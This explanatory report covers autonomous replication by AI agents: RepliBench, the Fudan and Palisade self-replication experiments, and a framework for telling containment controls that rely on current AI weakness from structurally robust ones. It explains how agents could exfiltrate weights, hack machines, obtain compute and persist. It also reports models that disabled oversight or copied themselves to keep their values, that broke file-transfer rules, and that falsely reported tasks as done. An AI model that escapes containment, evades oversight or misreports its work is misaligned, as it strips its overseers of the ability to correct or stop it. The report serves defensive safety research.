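# Containment controls that depend on AI weakness and controls that do not: what autonomous replication tests show

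## Autonomous replication and the controls meant to contain it

Autonomous replication means that an AI agent sets up working copies of itself on other computers, and keeps them running, without human help. It concerns people who work on AI safety because a developer who cannot reach every copy of a system can no longer correct it or switch it off. Loss of control is one of the four systemic risks that makers of general-purpose AI must assess under the European Union's code of practice. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous replication among eight properties that could contribute to it.

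A containment control is anything that keeps an AI agent from copying itself or gaining resources without authorisation, or from acting outside its permissions. Existing controls include banks' identity checks on customers, companies' monitoring of traffic leaving their networks, and the fact that a large model will not fit on a small computer. Some of these controls would probably hold against a much more capable agent, but others hold only because present agents are bad at a particular task. As long as agents keep failing at that task, an observer may find it hard to tell the two kinds apart.

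### What there is to copy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals, with little or no human oversight. An agent has two main parts, the model and the scaffold. The model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act.

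A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs the scaffold to carry out actions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how the two work together. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of the kinds of action available. The model may write out some reasoning before it writes its chosen action, such as running code or opening a web page. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the text, and sends it all back to the model. To summarise a file, for example, the model might ask for the file in one step, receive its contents, and write the summary in the next. Longer tasks repeat this loop many times, and some scaffolds let the model hand part of the work to a second agent that starts afresh.

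An agent consists mostly of files, so in principle anyone who can move the files to a suitable computer can run a second one. The weights make up nearly all of the data. An agent that copied only its scaffold could still work by sending requests over the internet to a model on the developer's servers, but the developer could cut off the copy by refusing those requests. A copy with its own weights does not depend on the developer.

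### Why a copy would be hard to recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or stop it for every user at once, but it cannot do this to copies of the weights that somebody else holds. The best evidence of this comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point out that such a release is irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but people who stored a copy can keep using it or post it elsewhere. Copies that an agent made of itself would be at least as hard to collect, and they would already be running.

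In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, studied whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected household devices. They argue that such a replicator would be hard to shut down because there is no central point from which to do so, though it might spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days.

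The number of possible copies also makes the danger harder to estimate. Kinniment and colleagues observe that once a system can multiply outside human control, an assessor has to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years. The copies might spend money on more copies, improve their own scaffolds or train better successors. At that scale, even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious harm. The range of outcomes is wide, though, and a self-replicating agent might be no worse than a persistent spam program.

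Experts disagree about how likely this is. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Centre for Security and Emerging Technology thought the scenario reasonable to consider but warned against reading it as a prediction. Both were discussing how worried people should be now, and neither offered a way to recall a replicator that had already spread. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed conflict. But they looked only at models available up to mid-2025, so their rating is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

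### Four capabilities, and what stands in the way of each

*RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is a set of tests for the skills that replication would require. To choose the tests, the institute's researchers adapted fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an event they want to prevent, ask what would have to happen for it to occur, and then ask the same about each answer. The researchers continued until they reached items they could test, which gave them 20 families of tasks. Four capabilities are near the top of the tree, and an agent would need all of them.

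**Obtaining weights.** The agent must get its own weights out of an environment someone else controls. Network monitoring is an ordinary safeguard because large transfers are conspicuous. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly on how much "noise" an agent would make by sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time it reached a new machine. Not every company monitors its network well, and the safeguard depends on how well people or programs read the alerts.

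**Obtaining resources.** To run copies of itself, an agent must acquire computing power or the money to pay for it. Opening a bank account requires passing a know-your-customer (KYC) check, an identity check that banks and some other firms must make before providing a service. The UK AI Security Institute built a simple simulated KYC check, and the models it tested failed completely. The institute concluded that the models would face significant barriers in traditional finance without human help.

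To **replicate onto compute** (computing power), the agent must install a copy on a new machine and get it working. The machine needs enough memory to hold the model. GLM-5.2, a capable open-weight model, has 744 billion parameters (roughly, weights) and takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The simulated Android devices in Anthropic's experiments could not hold it. This memory limit is a containment control, although nobody set it for that purpose.

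**Persistence.** The copies must keep their access to the new machines and stay outside human control for long periods. If they run on rented servers, the cloud company can suspend the account once it notices something wrong. That safeguard depends on detection and on one company being able to act. Copies on household devices would be spread across thousands of owners, most of whom would not know that anything was running.

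Since an agent needs all four capabilities to replicate, reliably blocking any one of them would be enough to stop it. But a safeguard often blocks one route to a capability and leaves others open. A KYC check keeps an agent out of the banking system, but the agent would not need a bank if it could use a payment method without such a check or get computing power without paying. Monitoring at the developer's own site does nothing to contain a model whose weights are already public. The importance of a safeguard also depends on how the model is deployed. Bengio and colleagues compare an agent with access to cloud infrastructure, which may be able to create new servers, with a customer service chatbot that cannot. Both could use the same model, but a safeguard that is important for the agent might be unnecessary for the chatbot.

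### The 2023 definition

The idea of testing for this predates the institute's work. In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues were at ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which has since become a separate organisation called METR. They thought that existing benchmarks gave little information about danger, because those benchmarks mostly posed short, self-contained problems, while risk depends on what a system does in real environments. So they proposed to measure a cluster of abilities that they named "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

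- make money, for instance through freelance work or crime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its weights and scaffold on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

They then built four example agents from the GPT-4 and Claude models available at the time and gave them 12 tasks they believed were all easier than replicating in the wild. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

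The last item on their list is the "adaptation" in the name, which the institute's four capabilities do not list separately. It may well matter most for containment. Two agents may both fail a test of one barrier, but an agent that then looks for another way is harder to contain than one that gives up.

The 2023 definition deliberately does not require a system to be able to steal its own weights or escape from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still limit the risk after a leak or theft, when the weights might be freely available to the system and criminals might have trained it further for their own ends. If the definition had required the ability to steal weights, a model able to earn money, rent servers and run copies of itself could have fallen below the threshold merely because its developer had good security, and a single breach would have invalidated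 that reassuring result.

The institute reasonably added obtaining weights back in, since it wanted to cover the whole path from a controlled environment to a population of running copies. Still, the 2023 choice to leave it out has held up well. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. An open-weight model's weights are already available, so only the other three of the institute's four capabilities can limit its ability to replicate.

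### Being able to replicate and being inclined to

The 2023 tests measured only whether agents were able to replicate, not whether they were inclined to try. Developers had trained both GPT-4 and Claude to refuse unethical requests, so the agents sometimes declined a task. To keep these refusals from affecting the results, the human overseers overrode them and let the run continue. In one run they did so ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions.

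An assessment of risk should consider both capability and propensity. Bengio and colleagues say that capabilities alone are not sufficient for a loss of control, because a system must also have a propensity to use them against human intentions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in the study of propensity how often and why AI systems use such capabilities. It also raises the possibility that people will deliberately release highly agentic systems. In that case the inclination can come from a person, and a model's own good behaviour protects less than it appears to, particularly where users can retrain the model.

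The evidence on whether models are inclined to replicate is mixed. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously, and it warned that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model would attempt it. But an agent with no wish for independence might still take extra computing power because it helped with a task. One explanation, from 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, is that training rewards models for very aggressively solving the problems they are given, by whatever means they can find.

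When it introduced RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute cited experiments in which leading models tried to disable oversight or copy themselves out of human control in order to achieve a goal or preserve their values. It argued that these results together suggest that models can recognise independence from human oversight as useful for many purposes, and that the main barriers to their seeking it outside experiments "may relate to models' capabilities, rather than their motivations".

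The "may" is warranted because researchers arranged the situations in those experiments, and behaviour in an arranged conflict is uncertain evidence about behaviour in real work. The institute's own tests also give some evidence that motivation is sometimes a barrier. Some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to go on, and others skipped subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. But the remark matters even if it is only partly right. If inability is a large part of what holds agents back, some safeguards work only because of what present models cannot do.

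All the models failed the KYC check, but the UK AI Security Institute expected scores on this task to improve substantially with later models, because image generation had already advanced since it ran the tests. The same check could therefore become less effective each year at keeping AI agents out of the banking system. A memory limit doesn't weaken as models become more capable, since a terabyte of weights will not fit on a device with a few gigabytes of memory. But it stops only models of that size, and Zhou and Freeman expect much smaller ones to acquire the necessary skills soon.

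## What makes a control capability-contingent or structurally robust

The KYC check and the memory limit both stop the agents that researchers have tested, but only the KYC check gets easier to pass as agents become more skilful. To make this difference precise, let c be an agent's capability, including what its scaffold and tools add to the model. Let f(c) be the chance that a control fails at least once in a given period, say a year, against an agent of capability c that is trying to get past it. The definition assumes the agent is trying so that f(c) doesn't depend on propensity. Otherwise, a bank's identity check would seem effective against an agent that never tried to open an account.

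The definitions also need a tolerable level of failure and a range of capability, from the best current agents to the most capable ones that anyone is relying on the control to stop.

A control is capability-contingent if its f(c) is tolerable for current agents but becomes intolerable somewhere in the range that future models may reach. It works now only because current agents fail at some task. A control is structurally robust if a physical limit, an enforced rule or an accountable institution keeps its f(c) tolerable across an entire stated range. A control that already fails too often is neither.

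"Capability" also has an older, unrelated meaning in computing. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use some object. Under "capability-based security", a program can open a file only if it holds the right ticket. Such a system enforces a rule, so it might well be a structurally robust control.

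### Two invented curves

Suppose, using invented numbers, that today's best agents score 4 on some capability scale. Planners want protection against agents that score up to 8, and they will accept a 3% chance of failure a year.

| Capability of the agent | Yearly chance of failure, contingent control | Yearly chance of failure, robust control |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (best present agents) | 0.7% | 1% |
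| 5 | 5% | 1% |
| 6 | 27% | 1% |
| 7 | 73% | 1.5% |
| 8 (top of the stated range) | 95% | 2% |
| 9 (outside the range) | 99% | 30% |

The contingent control follows an S-shaped curve, f(c) = 1/(1 + e^(13 − 2c)), a common way to model success at a task as skill grows. The robust control's curve is almost flat up to c = 8, because most of its failures, such as a technician plugging in the wrong cable, have nothing to do with the agent's skill. The control fails at 9. This doesn't refute a claim that it is robust up to 8, but anyone relying on it would want to know that it fails just above that level.

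The contingent control works slightly better against present agents, so a planner who chose between the two using today's test results would choose the wrong one. Those tests supply only the top row of the table, and the other rows have to come from an argument about why the control holds.

Treating capability as one number is a simplification. An agent may write excellent code but perform very badly on a video call, so c has to mean ability at whatever the control demands. The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1%, ten attempts give about a 1% chance, and a thousand give 63%. A control can therefore start to fail because more copies are trying, even if no agent has become more capable, so a stated range should cover the number of attempts as well as skill.

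### Physical limits

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2014) explains physical safety with the phrase "can't rather than don't". For example, two workers at a punch press have to push four buttons between them before it will operate. If either worker is out of position, the press can't run, so nobody has to remember a safety rule.

A physical limit makes a control structurally robust only if it restricts something the agent needs for the harmful act, and if skill can change neither the limit nor the need. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz gives an example from water treatment in *Inherently Safer Plants*. Operators can control the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. Any excess carbon dioxide won't dissolve, so they cannot overdose the water however badly they blunder.

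The memory limit on household devices is harder to classify. A model's skill cannot change the limit, but replication can require less memory as smaller models become capable of it. The limit is therefore a robust control on models above a certain size, but not on replication in general. A planner who wants to make the broader claim also has to forecast how small a capable model could get.

A solid object isn't necessarily a physical limit. Kletz points out that fire insulation works without anyone switching it on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Similarly, an unplugged network cable blocks all traffic only while it stays unplugged. If an agent could talk a technician into plugging it in, the control is only as strong as the procedure that governs the technician.

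### Enforced rules

A rule counts only together with the mechanism that enforces it. Saltzer and Schroeder say the mechanism must check every access to every object, which they call complete mediation, and must refuse access by default. A mistake then tends to block a legitimate action, and somebody notices. Operating system designers add that the programs under control must be unable to bypass or alter the mechanism.

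To be structurally robust against AI agents, a control must also make its decisions without relying on a test that an agent could pass. If a bank enforces the rule "only humans may open an account" by looking at a photograph, the rule's strength depends on how hard it is to produce a convincing photograph.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes an experiment that illustrates how much depends on the mechanism. An agent working for one organisation held a restricted file and had to pass the job to a specialist. An outside specialist often offered a higher payoff, but the agent was forbidden to send the file there without authorisation. Each arrangement ran for 384 episodes, split among four model families.

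| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation, out of 384 |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Short written rule in the prompt | 27 |
| Detailed written rule in the prompt | 0 |
| Software guard using a record that the agent's work could change | 22 |
| Software guard using a record that the agent could not change | 0 |

The two zeros have different causes. Under the detailed written rule, the agents never attempted a forbidden transfer. Under the better guard, they attempted a forbidden transfer in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked every attempt. Since f(c) assumes an agent that is trying, and a written instruction does not stop such an agent, the instruction's f(c) is close to 100% at every level of capability. The instruction scored perfectly because the four models in the experiment were inclined to follow it. The guard's score comes from its design, so it is more likely to carry over to other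 models.

The weaker guard behaved like a contingent control. All 22 of its failures came in the 96 episodes where ordinary handling of the file could make the permission record more lenient than the original rule. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of them and a Mistral model for the other four, while the Gemini and GPT models got nothing past the guard. Anyone who had tested it on those last two alone would have seen a perfect record. (The models may have differed in inclination as well as skill, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.)

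Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, went further and proved that an enforced rule holds whatever the AI does. They studied PocketFlow, a small framework of the kind this report calls a scaffold, and modelled the AI as an unspecified procedure that might return any action the framework's interface allows. They then wrote an abstract description of safe behaviour and showed that every step the real framework can take matches a safe step in the description. They checked the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The proof covers every possible action, including those a superhumanly clever agent would choose.

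The proof assumes that everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the checked interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. An agent that found a flaw in the underlying operating system could bypass the interface. The proof also depends on the checking tools and on the written policy being the right one. Moon and Varshney's list of these dependencies does not include the AI, and an engineer can examine everything on it without knowing how capable the next model will be.

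### Accountable institutions

Abdullah X uses "institution" broadly, for any system that gives agents rules, tracks who may do what and determines what happens after an intervention, all of which software could do. An accountable institution in the narrower sense needed here consists of people who have a duty to act and who answer to somebody if they don't. They need the power to stop or reverse an agent's actions, and evidence that reaches them by a route the agent doesn't control.

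Such an institution can keep f(c) low even though an agent may fool any one of its members. An agent has to pass an identity check only once, but an investigator can come back the next week, question the landlord, compare two sets of records and freeze the account. To defeat the institution, the agent has to keep deceiving people who can change their methods.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe a related idea, compromise recording, using the example of a flimsy file cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get the papers out only by damaging the cabinet, and the next legitimate user will see the damage. Saltzer and Schroeder doubt that the idea suits computers, because a clever attacker can repair logical damage and erase the record of it. This is why evidence of an agent's actions needs to be kept where the agent can't alter it. A bank statement held by the bank is more useful to an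 investigator than a log file on the machine the agent was using.

This is the weakest of the three grounds because no law of physics or proof supports it, and what track record institutions have comes mainly from dealing with human offenders, whose abilities vary much less than those of the AI systems considered here. Institutions also take time to act. One that reliably uncovers fraud within a month is a good control on an agent renting servers under a false name, but it does little about copies that have already spread to devices nobody can recall.

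### What chemical engineering contributes

The closest parallel to this distinction outside computing is Kletz's work on plant safety, which followed a 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Murphy and Ackroyd attribute the explosion mainly to a poorly engineered bypass. But they note that the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less flammable material, or had not kept it above its normal boiling point. Designers usually identified hazards and then added equipment to control them. Kletz, whose slogan was "what you don't have, can't leak", wanted them to avoid hazards in the first place by using smaller quantities, safer materials or fewer dangerous operations.

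For AI agents, this means asking whether an agent needs a dangerous form of access before asking how well someone can guard that access. If an agent has no connection to the storage that holds its weights, nobody has to estimate how well it could hide a large transfer.

The comparison fails in two ways. First, Kletz divides controls differently. He would rank a pressure relief valve below removing the pressure, because the valve is added equipment. Yet it opens at a set threshold whatever caused the pressure to rise, and Moon and Varshney cite it as a model for their own work. Many structurally robust controls are also added on in this way. Second, an agent can search for weaknesses, unlike a flammable liquid in a pipe. Engineers can use the record of similar pipes to estimate how often a pipe will leak, but the record of past agents may be a poor guide to an agent that searches harder and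 better.

### What cryptography contributes

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of secrecy. The first is information-theoretic security, which a cipher has if an attacker with unlimited time and computing power still could not read the message. Claude Shannon founded the theory of this kind of secrecy in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). The standard example is the one-time pad, in which the sender shifts each letter of the message by a random amount, using a key that is as long as the message and never reused. If the encrypted letter is K, it could equally well have come from any of the 26 letters, because every shift was equally likely. An eavesdropper who sees the K therefore learns nothing about the original letter, however intelligent they are.

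Most encryption in use has only computational security. Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* gives the standard definition, which is that the best method of breaking the cipher needs at least N operations, for some very large N. The textbook adds that nobody can prove this of any known practical system. Cryptographers know only how many operations the best attack found so far needs, and a better method could reduce that number suddenly.

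The one-time pad is evidence that f(c) can stay flat however large c gets, at least for one narrow task. Computational security is the more useful model because its guarantee holds for a limited range of attackers. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, so the password might be adequate against that person. A computer making a million guesses a second would finish in under half a second. Whether the password is good enough depends on which attacker the owner expects.

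The comparison is limited because breaking a cipher is a single, well-defined problem, while containment can fail in many ways. An agent that cannot break the encryption on a file might find the key or persuade someone to hand it over. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may create false confidence in the whole system. They also noted that when systematic attack is hopeless, an attacker will wait for a hardware failure or search for an implementation error, and that it is very hard to estimate how long either would take.

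A control is contingent if it would fail once the agent understood it, because it depends on the agent's ignorance. This quick test comes from Kerckhoffs's principle, the other import from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist August Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers, which Petitcolas (2023) gives in English in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*. The second is that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble, so that security lies only in the choice of key. Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". This assumption is realistic for AI agents, since a model may have read a control's documentation during training or may be able to read its code while working.

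A control can satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle and still be capability-contingent, because the principle covers an attacker's knowledge but not their skill. For example, banks publish what their identity checks require. Even if publication doesn't weaken a check, an agent skilled enough to meet the requirements can still get past it.

### Three hard cases

Two locks that no current agent can pick can belong to different classes, because current results only show how they perform at the low end of the capability range, not how they would perform against more capable agents. If the owner has no other reason to trust a lock, the cautious course is to treat it as capability-contingent. It may be structurally robust if the owner can show that picking it would take more guesses than any agent in the stated range could make, and that there is no easier way in.

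A human approver who relies on an agent's own account of what it wants to do is a contingent control, because the agent could deceive them. Adding a second approver delays the rise in f(c) but does not prevent it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this measure, which they call separation of privilege, because no single deception is then sufficient. Suppose an agent can deceive each approver 5% of the time. If the two judge independently, it deceives both only 0.25% of the time. But a later agent that can deceive each of them 60% of the time gets past both 36% of the time. If both approvers read the same summary written by the agent, their errors will tend to coincide, and the second adds little even now. Approval would be more robust if approvers had a source of facts that the agent could not edit and the power to reverse a decision later.

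The last case is a law that binds companies rather than software, such as a requirement that cloud providers know who their customers are. An agent has no legal duties and cannot be fined, so the law limits it only through what the provider does to comply. The same legal wording could produce either kind of control. If the provider complies by running an automated identity test, the control is still capability-contingent. The provider is part of an accountable institution when it must also investigate and suspend suspicious accounts, under a regulator that punishes neglect.

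### Is every control contingent in the end?

A sceptic could argue that there are no structurally robust controls at all:

1. For every control, there is some level of capability at which an agent would defeat it.
2. If a more capable agent could defeat a control, that control is capability-contingent.
3. So every control is capability-contingent.
4. Controls therefore differ only in how much capability it takes to defeat them, which is a difference of degree.

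The first premise is close to true, and the engineers would mostly accept it. Kletz wrote that inherently safer designs do not guarantee absolute safety, and according to AIChE, chemical engineers tend to prefer the term "inherently safer" to "inherently safe" for that reason. The one-time pad is an exception in theory, but people still have to make, deliver and guard the keys.

The argument fails at its second premise, which leaves out the range. Every bridge will collapse under some load, but a weight limit of 40 tonnes is still true and useful. Engineers generally define robustness this way, as the persistence of a property under a specified set of disturbances. A control that keeps f(c) low for c from 4 to 8 is robust over that range even if it fails at 9, so the third step doesn't follow.

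Much of the fourth step is right, because someone has to choose the range and the tolerable level of failure. If planners in the invented example moved the top of their range from 8 to 9, the robust control would no longer count as robust, even though the control itself had not changed. The claim that a control is "structurally robust" is therefore incomplete without a range. The range is also a forecast of what coming models will be able to do, and it can be badly wrong.

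Still, the controls differ in what sets their failure rates, not only in degree. Suppose a control is simple enough for reviewers to estimate a 2% chance that it contains any flaw an agent in the range could use. Because an agent can exploit only flaws that exist, f(c) from that source cannot exceed 2% anywhere in the range, and the agent's skill affects only how much of the 2% turns into actual failures. An identity check has no such ceiling, because passing it depends directly on the agent's skill. Reviewers can improve their estimate for the simple control by examining it, but for the identity check they have to keep testing agents and start again whenever a better one appears.

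The ceiling is useful only when it is low, which in practice favours small, simple mechanisms. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that penetration exercises on many large general-purpose systems had all found ways to get unauthorised access. In such a system, the chance that some flaw exists is close to 100%, so the only protection is the difficulty of finding it. A large piece of security software can therefore look like an enforced rule and still be a capability-contingent control.

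## What replication tests have measured since 2023

Researchers test for autonomous replication in two ways. A component task covers one step that replication probably requires, such as renting a server. In an end-to-end test, the agent must complete the whole sequence in a single run. Most of the early evidence came from component tasks, and agents did badly on them. Since 2025 several groups have run end-to-end tests, and some agents have passed. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because agents in the end-to-end tests started with several things that they had to get for themselves in the component tasks.

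### The 2023 tests

Kinniment and colleagues set 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to tricking a volunteer student into revealing their login details. Others included creating a Bitcoin wallet and installing an open-weight model on a rented server. The researchers made 48 runs, enough for each of the four agents to try each task once, and a person graded every run as complete, partially complete or not complete. For most tasks the agent started with working accounts. Agents often failed to sign up for web services, and without those accounts, these failures could have hidden how well they did the other steps.

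The agents usually made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they didn't recover when something went wrong. In the deception task, one agent took more than a hundred actions. Early on it researched a different person with the student's name, then used that person's details in its message.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate in the wild. They cautioned that the results covered only four agents, and that someone could build a better one from the same model by training it further or writing a better scaffold. They also thought the tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models, which they defined as models trained with about 100 times as much effective computing power.

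### RepliBench and what pass@10 means

In spring 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published results for seven leading models on RepliBench, its 20 families of component tasks. The best model had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest variants it managed this for nine. (The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Anthropic.)

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. The formula given earlier for repeated independent attempts applies here too, and with ten attempts it turns a low success rate into a high score:

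| Success rate on one attempt | Pass@10 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 6.7% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

A model could therefore score above 50% on pass@10 for a task that it fails more than nine times out of ten. Pass@10 is a reasonable measure when an agent can try again after a failure, for example by applying to another cloud provider after one turns it away. If the first failed attempt would alert somebody who then locks the agent out, pass@1 is the better guide. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that fails for the same reason every time gains nothing from extra attempts.

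UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, uses the average success rate over ten repeats of each task, a much stricter measure than pass@10. On 11 of the 20 families, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models were above 60%. These figures aren't comparable with the spring ones because the measure and the tasks both differ, and the 11 families might be easier or harder than the nine that the institute left out.

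The models' strengths and weaknesses were similar in spring and summer. They did best at obtaining computing power: they could navigate cloud providers' websites, choose machines of a suitable size and make cryptocurrency payments. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, though they all failed the identity check. They did worse at installing copies on new machines and keeping access to those machines. Recursive replication, one of the harder task families, required an agent to set up a copy across a network of machines, and the copy had to be able to do the same. Models also struggled to get weights past the more realistic security measures.

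The institute thought the strong results came from tasks with well-defined interfaces. That seems plausible, because a sign-up form rejects a bad entry immediately, while an agent building a lasting installation from scratch may not discover a bad decision until much later.

These scores could understate or overstate what the models can do in practice. Some models reported finishing a task when they had done nothing, and others stopped early despite instructions to continue, so a different scaffold might have improved their results. UK AISI says it may be underestimating the models' maximum ability because it often could not train them further and gave them less computing power than they could have used. But the tasks are simplified versions of real actions, and the institute considered models unlikely to replicate under real conditions.

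### The Fudan tests

By early 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also tested their models on component tasks, and both reported that the models managed only a few of them. In contrast, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reported that 11 of 32 systems built on weaker models replicated at least once in ten trials. The group, at Fudan University in Shanghai, used the same scaffold for every model.

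Each system ran in a container, a walled-off environment that behaves much like a separate computer. The researchers instructed it to create a running copy of itself in a second container. To do this, the system had to copy its weights and scaffold across, install the necessary software and start both parts. The researchers left some items off the list of required software, so the system also had to identify what was missing. Models with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours, and smaller ones had 40 minutes. A trial succeeded if the new copy was running and answered a greeting.

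The two best systems, built on Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, succeeded in seven trials out of ten. A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. Success rates rose with the models' scores on LiveBench, a general benchmark, with a correlation of 0.69. No system with a LiveBench score below about 39 replicated.

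The count of "eleven of 32" uses a lenient standard, since a system needed only one success in ten trials. The systems also had a lot of help, because the prompt contained the address and login details of the service that allocated the second container. Pan and colleagues count this step as acquiring resources and modelled the login procedure on Google's cloud platform, but the agent only had to use a password correctly. It didn't have to earn money, prove an identity or get past any security.

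Stronger models had apparently failed where these succeeded, which Pan and colleagues attribute to poor elicitation, meaning that the companies had not made enough effort to bring out their models' best performance. The Fudan scaffold made the model write down what it had learned, what was still missing and its next three steps before each action. The companies had not published enough about their own scaffolds for anyone to check this explanation. The tasks also differed. OpenAI's included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, which the Fudan systems never needed. Elicitation and easier conditions may both have contributed, but their effects can't be separated in this study.

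### The Palisade tests

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research removed one of these forms of help. They gave their agents no password for the second machine, so the agents had to break into it. Each agent then had to copy a model and its scaffold across and get the copy answering requests. The team ran more than a thousand experiments.

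The conditions were still very favourable. The researchers built the targets themselves, each with a single, easily exploited flaw and no defences. The prompt named the machine to attack. That machine already had enough disk space and graphics processors to run the model, and anyone who exploited the flaw could obtain its login details. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real web applications rarely expose such details.

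Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, because their weights stay on their developers' servers. They instead copied Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The Qwen models copied their own weights.

| Model and release date | Runs without a refusal | Took control of target | Copied the weights | Working copy | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% | 6% |
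| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 47 | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | 85 | 91% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 36 | 94% | 81% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% | 27% |

Only the last column includes runs in which the model refused the task. Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their headline figures, which makes sense for a study of ability. This omission matters most for GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of 82 runs.

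The headline result rose from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart. All of the improvement came after the break-in, since Claude Opus 4 already took control of the target in every run. The target was too easy to show whether the Claude models had improved at that step. Later models got better at copying the weights and getting the new installation to work, two steps at which the UK AI Security Institute had found models weak in 2025. That weakness had mostly gone by early 2026, at least on a machine with suitable hardware and no defences.

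Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They saved the state of machines on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had installed itself, then used them to attack new targets. The success rate was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If those rates are independent, the chance of completing all three steps with one attempt at each is about 0.1%. A real agent could try again if nobody had noticed its earlier attempts.

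In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention. The researchers had set up every machine in advance so that the same address led to the next target. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but one run is very little evidence of how often it would work.

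### The critics and the authors' reply

Security specialists mostly accepted the results but questioned their importance. Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the outcome to be far less frightening at a company with even a medium level of monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks and said a full language model is much harder to move than an ordinary worm (a small program that copies itself between computers). He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up attacks they already make.

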